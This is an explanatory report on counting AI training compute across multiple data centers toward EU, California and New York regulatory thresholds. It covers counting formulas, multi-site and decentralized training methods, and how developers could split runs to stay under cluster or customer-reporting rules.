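# Counting Training Compute Across Several Data Centers Toward AI Regulatory Thresholds

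## Background: compute thresholds and training in several data centers

A compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on an AI developer once training a model takes more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The European Union set the number at 10^25, and California and New York set it at 10^26. The largest developers now train some of their models in two or more data centers at once. Regulators therefore have to decide which operations count toward the total, and they need a way to check it.

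### What the laws count

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that AI chips use. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article first published in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car has traveled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

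A developer can work out the total from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time in seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, running for 100 days at 30% utilization, perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer has to reserve the chips, so it must decide the number and type of chips and the length of the run before it starts. It can guess utilization from past runs.

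Compute thresholds appeal to legislators largely because compute can be estimated before a model is trained. Legislators want duties to apply before a dangerous model is in use, and nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. The law journal article gives further reasons. Every model needs compute for training, and outsiders can verify the amount afterwards. Amounts near the thresholds cost many millions of dollars, so universities and small firms are not affected. Most importantly, compute is related to performance, as researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and the size of a model's prediction errors.

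Training compute is more loosely linked to what a model can do. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less reliable over time. The article cites estimates that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months, so a model just under the threshold today may match one that was well over it two years ago. It concludes that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and that lawmakers need a way to update it.

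There is also no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. The legal definitions include more than that run, and their wording differs from law to law.

### Model thresholds and cluster thresholds

A legal trigger can apply to a model or to a cluster of chips. A model threshold applies to the total compute used to train a model. A cluster threshold applies to the speed or size of a group of connected chips, whatever their owner does with them. Most of the dispute about multi-site training depends on which kind of threshold a critic has in mind.

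Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports both on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on computing clusters in a single data center with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At 30% utilization, a cluster of exactly that size takes about 39 days to perform 10^26 operations. Two clusters of half the size, training one model together from different cities, also take about 39 days. The model crosses the model threshold in either case, but neither of the smaller clusters crosses the cluster threshold.

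President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The thresholds now on the books in Europe, California and New York are all model thresholds.

| Rule | Model threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Applies since August 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
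| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | 10^26 operations | Signed March 2026; takes effect January 2027 |

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission can also place a model in that class based on its capabilities or impact. Providers of these models must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists the possible consequences of noncompliance: requests for information or access to the model, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and withdrawal of the model from the market.

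In the American state laws, the compute threshold is part of a definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. The definition includes computing power the developer "intends to use", so a company can come under the law during a training run. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

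New York's original act covered models that had passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as models distilled from them (trained on their outputs). According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment dropped both the cost test and the distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's definition almost word for word, and applies it to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, and *Regulating the Frontier*, a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, covers all three states.

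### Whether Europe will move its line

The EU's threshold is the lowest of these and faces the most pressure to change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary, which the Commission can do through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it drafts itself. In July 2025, the news service MLex reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. That October, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), published by the EU's Publications Office, proposed regular review periods for the threshold.

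An internal note then listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. Article 51 still had the old figure in September 2026, and no change seems to have followed.

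California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify this. Outside verification matters a good deal when a training run is spread over several sites.

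### How developers train one model at several sites

Multi-site training means training one model in two or more data centers under one developer's control. The usual method is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model. At each step the developer takes a batch of training data and divides it among the sites in proportion to their computing power. Each site runs its portion through its copy and calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The sites then exchange their gradients and average them:

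g = (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + bₙgₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here gᵢ is the average gradient at site i and bᵢ is the amount of data it processed. All sites apply the same g, so their copies are identical again when the next step begins.

In this arrangement, the model's training compute is simply the sum of the compute used at each site. Each piece of data in the batch passes through one copy of the model at one site, and the averaging adds a negligible number of operations, so the total is practically the same as if all the chips were in one building.

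Google's December 2023 technical report on Gemini 1.0 disclosed that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, was trained across multiple data centers. OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 when it released that model in February 2025. Neither company published the distances between the sites or each site's share of the work, which an outsider would need to calculate the total compute site by site.

For Gemini 2.5 there is slightly more to go on. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a study by a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that Google used data parallelism to split the run over several data center buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four of them, close together and perhaps on a single campus, but this is a guess from the amount of compute the model probably needed, which it puts between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The range happens to straddle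 the American threshold. Suppose the true figure were 2 × 10^26 and four buildings had shared the work equally. Each would have performed 5 × 10^25 operations, half of what California's definition requires, while the model as a whole stood at twice the line. (The EU's threshold is low enough that each building would have passed it alone.)

Companies are working on training across longer distances. NVIDIA has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has described plans for a network that would let it train across separate regions of its cloud, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

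### Electricity, and a ten-gigawatt example

The main reason to train a model across several data centers is the difficulty of getting enough power at one site. When Epoch AI wrote its study, xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis drew 350 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, drew 240, with plans to expand both beyond one gigawatt. Training clusters were projected to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said that some sites could readily take one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts to the grid were taking more than 55 months. Utilities also hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, whereas capacity built for several smaller loads in different regions would be easier to resell.

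Epoch AI examined whether a developer could train a model across several data centers built where spare power capacity already exists. Its hypothetical design placed a data center beside each of 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States and connected them with a 4,800 km ring of dedicated optical fiber. Each plant had roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The sites would hold a total of about 3.7 million of NVIDIA's GB200-generation chips. In 100 days at 30% utilization, they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run known at the time.

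Epoch AI examined whether exchanging gradients between sites would slow training too much. It assumed a model of 72 trillion parameters and about 1.8 million training steps, which leaves just under five seconds of computing per step. It allowed a twentieth of that, 250 milliseconds, for communication. Light in fiber takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the gradients takes about 190 more if neighboring sites are connected at 6 petabits per second, some 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The exchange therefore fits within the allowance, and even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would last at most five days longer.

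The network would cost about $410 million: $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. Building the data centers would cost around $90 billion, excluding chips, so the network adds less than 1%. These estimates are based on list prices and typical construction costs, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would have that much power available. Still, even if the network cost several times the estimate, it would remain a small fraction of the cost of building the data centers.

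A run like this would exceed today's model thresholds even if regulators counted each site's compute separately. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the smallest of the 23 sites, at about 300 megawatts, would perform 10^26 operations in a week. Splitting a run can bring a site's share below a threshold only if the whole run is no more than a small multiple of that threshold, as Gemini 2.5 may have been.

Decentralized training on this scale is feasible but has serious drawbacks. More links mean more points of failure, and a developer would need construction permits in many states. Some future training method might also need far more communication than long-distance fiber can carry. Epoch AI therefore thinks that developers will probably build campuses of several gigawatts first, and will spread a run across sites only when they can't find enough power in one place. It is a little vague about when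 developers would switch. Its closing forecast is that single sites will grow to about one gigawatt and that distributed clusters will take over for runs above ten gigawatts.

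## The case for one total per model, wherever the chips are

The simplest view is that training a model across several sites has no legal importance. The model's total compute is the same whether the chips are in one building or beside 23 power plants, and the developer knows that total because it planned the run. If this is right, a regulator only has to ask the developer for one number.

For ordinary data parallelism, it's hard to dispute that the developer knows the total training compute across its sites. It must know how much data each site processed to average their gradients correctly, so it already has figures for every site. The total is harder to know when some of the work is of another kind, such as generating training data or building on another company's model.

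### What the legal texts cover

Article 51(2) of the AI Act bases its presumption on "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", where "its" refers to the model. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that this includes computation for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Neither passage mentions sites, data centers or clusters.

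An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains the detailed counting rules. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex covers runs that mix chip types and runs in which the number of chips changes over time, but it has no rule for runs spread across several sites.

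Two other passages in the guidelines come closer to the question. One applies the obligations to any provider that places a model on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU. The other treats further development by someone else on the provider's behalf as part of the same model. A developer that rents half its chips from a cloud company abroad therefore still has to count the compute from those chips. Overall, the silence on multiple sites favors the one-total view, because the law applies to the model as a whole and an exception for a second site would have to be written into it.

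The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on them, and enforcement has begun. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

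The Commission's guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The bulletin probably has the year wrong rather than referring to a newer version, since it describes the same criterion for a general-purpose model (10^23 FLOP) as the Commission's text. If so, the 2025 counting rules still apply.

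California's statute is much shorter. Its total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Neither this definition nor New York's nearly identical one mentions sites. The two laws also don't come with counting rules like the EU's, so developers have to decide for themselves on questions such as whether generating synthetic data counts.

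### Adding up the sites

The Commission's annex describes two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based approach is the usual product of chips, seconds, peak speed and utilization:

C = N × L × H × U

The formula has no term for location. One of the European Commission's worked examples describes the run only by its chip type and a total of 370,000 chip-hours, so the result is the same wherever the chips ran.

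A developer might train a model at two sites, each with 4,000 chips. Each chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the annex's figure for NVIDIA's H100. The developer might also generate synthetic data for the model at a third site and keep that data private.

| Site | Chips | Days | Utilization | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: training | 4,000 | 60 | 40% | 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| B: training | 4,000 | 60 | 40% | 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
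| C: synthetic data | 2,000 | 30 | 20% | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | | | | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

Each training site is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but together they reach 1.64 × 10^25. Sites A and B together exceed the threshold even without site C. If the main run had lasted 35 days, however, A and B would have totaled 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and site C would have brought the total to 1.06 × 10^25.

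When the sites differ, the developer should calculate each one separately and then add the results:

C = N₁L₁H₁U₁ + N₂L₂H₂U₂ + …

Averaging the peak speeds and utilizations across sites and then applying the formula once can give the wrong total. Suppose one site has 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second and 50% utilization, and another has 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 1 × 10^15 and 25% utilization. The first site performs 1 × 10^18 FLOP per second and the second 0.25 × 10^18, for a total of 1.25 × 10^18. Applying the formula to all 2,000 chips with the average peak of 1.5 × 10^15 and the average utilization of 37.5% gives only 1.125 × 10^18, which is 10% too low.

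The error arises because the faster chips are also busier. If the slower chips were busier, averaging would overstate the total. The annex tells providers to weight peak speeds by the number of chips of each type, but it doesn't explain how to average utilization. Weighting utilization by each site's peak capacity gives an average of 41.7% in this example, which produces the correct total, but the developer still needs each site's figures to calculate it.

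Sites with identical chips can also have different peak speeds. Halving the precision of the numbers a chip uses, for example from 16 bits to 8, typically doubles its operations per second, and the Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision. So a site that trains in 8-bit numbers needs a higher value of H than one that uses 16-bit numbers.

### The permitted error and a second formula

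The European Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The 10% error from averaging is within this margin, but it could still put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, since a true total of 1.05 × 10^25 would be estimated as 9.45 × 10^24.

The margin is large enough that an acceptable estimate could put a model below the threshold when its true total is above it. For example, a model that took 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could be estimated at 9.7 × 10^24. The model trained at the three sites in the table would still exceed the threshold, because its lowest acceptable estimate would be about 1.3 × 10^25. The margin creates doubt only for models whose true total is less than 30% above the threshold.

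The annex's second approach starts from the model and its data. For a dense language model, in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two, and the backward pass, which calculates the corrections, takes about four.

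A model with 150 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens would take 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (1.8 × 10^13) = 1.62 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the total for sites A and B. This formula doesn't involve chips, so splitting the data among sites doesn't change the result. It can also help the developer catch mistakes. If its staff forgot one of two equal sites, the hardware formula would give about half as much as this one.

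*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two formulas for AI models. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is more than the 30% the Commission allows, but outsiders often have incomplete information, and a developer should do better. The simple version of the second formula can be quite accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

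Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18. An annex to the study proposes the harmonic mean instead, which makes little difference. The Commission requires only one estimate, with a description of the method.

### What belongs in the total

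Whether a site counts depends on the work done there, so rules on activities matter more than rules on location. Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything that might contribute to a model's capabilities unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. Their main reason is that training methods change quickly. Pre-training has used most of the compute so far, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used around 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training. Regulators can't predict the next method, so a fixed list of activities would soon be out of date. Counting by default also makes totals from different companies easier to compare.

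Under one total per model, a computation would count if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Both criteria concern what the computation does, so they apply the same way to a chip in the main data center and to one on another continent.

The Commission also starts from a broad rule and lists exceptions. The two approaches agree on most activities but differ on synthetic data and on some combinations of existing models.

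| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Does not count if other models could use the data |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Separately trained branches merged into one model | Counts | Counts, with any shared base counted once |
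| Existing models combined as a mixture of experts | All of them count | Only the largest counts |
| Training the parent of a distilled model | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | Usually does not count |
| Failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count |

The exceptions are hard to apply with the hardware formula, which counts everything a chip does. If a chip trains a model and does excluded work at the same time, utilization figures don't show how much compute went to each. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer would need separate hardware for each purpose. Using several sites can therefore make the count easier, because a data center that only runs experiments is simple to leave out.

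### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the best. Rejected samples can make up most of the compute. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If the developer keeps one token in ten, it uses about 20 operations per parameter to generate each token it keeps. Training on that token takes about six, assuming the generating model and the trained model are the same size.

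Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data when the data is reusable. They see generating data as more like preparing a dataset than training a model, since a developer can store the data and train several models on it. It is also hard to tell from a dataset which parts are synthetic or which model produced them. And they don't want the rules to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

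The Commission's position fits the recital better. It also counts every sample, including rejected ones, which addresses one of the study's objections, that the compute used per useful sample varies with the number rejected. The objection about data from elsewhere is harder to answer. A developer that buys samples from another company's closed model doesn't control the chips and may not know how large the model is, so it can't easily use either formula and has to guess at part of the total.

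In the 35-day example, the Commission's rule puts the model above the threshold, at 1.06 × 10^25, while the study's rule puts it below, at 9.6 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total. That would save a good deal of paperwork, but the allowance is generous for a model that is within about 6% of the threshold under either rule.

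They do count generated data when it depends on the current state of the model, as it often does in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took only about 10^11. If a developer ran the games at one site and the training at another, counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute.

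In reinforcement learning, a language model can learn by writing answers and training on the ones that score well. Writing the answers is inference, because the model runs without being updated, and developers can spread inference over smaller, distant data centers more easily than pre-training. The annex has no specific rule for reinforcement learning, but the answers contribute to the model's capabilities, so the Commission's general rule should cover the compute used to write them. California's definition names reinforcement learning but leaves open whether writing the answers counts along with the updates.

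### Merged, distilled and modified models

A developer can also train different versions of a model at different sites and then merge their parameters. The European Commission counts the compute that went into the merged parameters. Its annex doesn't cover how to count versions that share a starting point, but Erben and colleagues would count the shared compute once. If a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, copies it to two sites and trains each copy with another 3 × 10^24, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25. Each version alone totals 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

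Erben and colleagues are more lenient when a developer builds a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parts for each token, out of existing models. For ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, they would count only the compute of the largest, 10^25, whereas the Commission's wording suggests 10^26. They argue that such combinations mostly reuse abilities the parts already have, but concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. A developer with many data centers could easily train the parts separately, so the Commission's stricter reading seems safer.

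Distillation creates a larger gap. If a developer trains a parent model with 10^26 FLOP and uses its outputs to train a smaller model with 5 × 10^24, the parent's training compute doesn't count toward the smaller model's total. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to generate the outputs does count if the outputs remain private. The smaller model may still be below the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from a training run far above it. This gap would exist even if both runs took place in the same building.

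The total also depends on which company does the later training. Under the final guidelines, a provider's own later training always belongs to the same model. The draft would have allowed such training to create a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. An unrelated company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the model trained at sites A and B.

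This one-third rule can leave a model above the threshold with nobody responsible for it. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes both the model and that figure. A second company then trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The combined total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the first company never reached the threshold, and the second used less than a third of the original amount. On a literal reading of the guidelines, neither has to notify the Commission. But the one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission could still classify the modified model as one with systemic risk because of its capabilities.

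## The case that spreading training out defeats thresholds

A model's total training compute is the same however many sites a developer uses. But the American government has also written rules about single data centers, which a developer could avoid by splitting its training run. Critics of compute thresholds make the broader claim that once training can happen in many places at once, regulators will no longer be able to tell who has passed a threshold.

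### Rules tied to one data center

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set a model threshold of 10^26 operations, with no condition about location. Its cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second applied only to machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and had network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model fell into this class if training it took more than 10^26 operations and happened on a cluster of the kind just described, in a single data center. Because a model had to meet both conditions, a foreign customer could, on a literal reading, rent two smaller sites, pass 10^26 operations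 and stay outside the rule.

The gap was large enough for two data centers, each well below the line of 10^20 FLOP per second, to reach 10^26 FLOP together in under a month. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a cluster needs about 101,000 chips to reach 10^20. Two data centers with about 61,000 chips each have individual peaks of 6 × 10^19 and a combined peak of 1.2 × 10^20. At 40% utilization, they run at a combined 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days.

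The order didn't specify a number format, which makes the result less certain. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so by that measure each of the two sites would exceed the cluster threshold. Three sites with 40,000 chips each would be under it in either format.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, and of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 300 Gbit/s. The proposed definition of a cluster required "data center networking" to connect the machines transitively, meaning that a chain of fast links leads from each machine to every other, but it had no explicit co-location requirement. Two sites joined by fast fiber might therefore have counted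 as one cluster, though it was unclear whether "data center networking" included links between facilities or only the wiring inside one.

| Rule | Trigger | A 25-day run split between the two 61,000-chip sites |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order: models | More than 10^26 operations | Covered |
| Executive order: clusters | 10^20 operations per second in one data center | Not covered at 16-bit speed |
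| Executive order: foreign cloud customers | More than 10^26 operations on such a cluster | Not covered at 16-bit speed |
| 2024 proposal: training runs | More than 10^26 operations | Covered |
| 2024 proposal: clusters | More than 10^20 operations per second, linked at over 300 Gbit/s | Covered if the link between the sites is fast enough and counts |

The department expected the proposal to affect 15 companies at most. The department took comments until October 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying order three months later. It does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal.

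Today's laws set thresholds only for models, and a developer can't avoid those by splitting a training run across data centers. But the gap in the cluster rules could reappear in any law that requires data centers to watch for large customers.

### Customers who split their work

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* mainly criticizes laws of that sort. The policy writer Dean Ball published the essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, soon after the veto of SB 1047. Ball considers know-your-customer rules, which require compute providers to identify customers and keep records of them. Checking every customer would be a huge burden, so legislators limit the duty to customers who use a lot of compute. SB 1047 would have applied it to those who used enough to train a model covered by the bill. Ball objects that when the limit is published, anyone who wants to stay anonymous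 knows they only have to keep the work at each facility below it.

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP per customer, and a customer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 equally among four unrelated providers. Each provider sees 3 × 10^25, less than a third of the limit, and has no duty to ask who the customer is. The customer has still trained a frontier model under California's definition and owes the state the same reports as if it had used one provider. But only the customer now has a record of the whole run, and it is unlikely to volunteer that record after deliberately splitting the run.

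Ball is concerned about "some other actor" doing this, and not much about OpenAI or the other leading companies. He also admits that when he was writing, nobody knew whether a developer could split a run among data centers with different owners, or among different types of chips. He expected progress anyway, because almost everyone in AI stood to gain. Large companies were short of power in any one place, universities had a few hundred chips each that they could pool, and Chinese developers had to make the most of limited hardware under American export controls. Methods developed for these reasons could also become available to someone who wants to evade a threshold.

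### Training with little communication

In ordinary data parallelism, the sites exchange gradients after every step, which requires very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a single exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days over a typical home connection, which uploads at 60 megabits per second. The training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years.

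DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. It then works out how far each parameter has moved since the last exchange, and the groups average these movements:

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₘ)] / M

Here θ stands for the parameters all groups started from, θ₁ to θₘ for each group's parameters at the end of the round, and M for the number of groups. The developer uses Δ to update the shared model, and every group starts the next round from the updated model. Rounds can be as long as 500 steps with only a small loss in quality, which would cut the 5,000 years in the example to about ten. Developers also compress what they send, and a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while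 training continues.

In both versions the groups still have to keep pace with one another, so one broken machine can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes this requirement. Once a minimum number of groups have reported, a central program merges their work, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that fails can rejoin later. Google's goal was to make training more reliable. In its simulation of 2.4 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, a conventional run spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for a run with 16 independent groups. The team's physical experiments used only about a thousand chips.

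These methods reduce communication but not the compute that counts toward a threshold. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group reports how many tokens it has processed, so the developer can estimate total compute from the parameter and token counts.

Low-communication training tends to increase the total compute that the law counts, because the groups' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and learn less from each operation. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight has the same effect on a model's performance as dividing its training compute by 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six. A model that needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP in one data center would then need 1.2 × 10^26, and would cross the American threshold only because its developer had spread the training out. The trend may not hold for that many groups.

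### One coordinator or many contributors

Low-communication methods have very different users, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often confuse two of the uses. In what they call distributed training, one organization coordinates several distant clusters (multi-site training). In decentralized training, which today's internet-based training approximates, a community contributes the machines and nobody has central control.

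Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to use multi-site training to get around their power shortages and stay ahead. Most of the risks they list concern smaller or less visible developers. One is compute structuring, in which someone divides a run among several cloud companies so that no part triggers a rule. This is more practical when the sites exchange data rarely, which also leaves less network traffic for a provider to notice. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

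They also expect powerful models to spread to more groups, and they worry about how a government could stop a dangerous training run. A government can order a company to shut down a data center, but if thousands of machines coordinate with each other and replace any that drop out, there may be no one to receive the order. No training network had reached that stage when they wrote, though some developers were aiming for it.

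*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that raises a related problem about ownership, because each participant holds only one part of the model. (It is unrelated to AGORA, the database of AI laws.) The startup Pluralis Research used the system to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards that joined and left during the run. The design is meant to ensure that no participant ever has the complete model, so a regulator who wanted to test it couldn't just ask one of them for a copy.

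In practice, though, Pluralis operated the services that admitted machines to the run, monitored it and saved its progress, so a regulator would know which company to contact. The startup also published the numbers of parameters and tokens, from which the run's total compute could be estimated.

### How large internet-based runs are

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest internet-based run whose developers have published details. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which few people have at home. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU's threshold is about 21 times as high, and the American one about 210 times.

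Covenant-72B performs respectably for its size, scoring 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much data, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B shows that many owners can train one model together, which was one of Ball's open questions. Pluralis has since shown that mixed hardware can train a model too, but on a smaller scale, with a run of about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. For the same chip capacity, that run did 63% as much training as a conventional run on H100s.

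Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that internet-based training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. The largest internet-based runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because the organizers would struggle to gather enough machines. Frontier companies have little reason to help, as they can afford more efficient data centers.

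Internet-based training can reach the legal thresholds more easily than it can catch up with the frontier, because the thresholds stay fixed unless legislators change them. If the largest internet-based run grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. Recent growth looks slower. INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained in late 2024, took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the largest run has grown about eightfold in 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, training would pass the first threshold in early 2028 and the second in 2029. A volunteer project could therefore cross both thresholds this decade while remaining far behind the leading companies.

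There may be enough hardware to train a large model across many scattered computers. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the American one. This is only a rough guide, since training a model requires much more communication between computers than simulating proteins does, and Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the figure directly to training.

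### Known companies and hidden ones

The argument that multi-site training defeats thresholds is weak for well-known companies. Google and OpenAI disclosed their multi-site runs themselves. These companies are widely known to build frontier models, and a regulator can ask them for their totals. They might give a wrong figure, but they could also do that for training at a single site.

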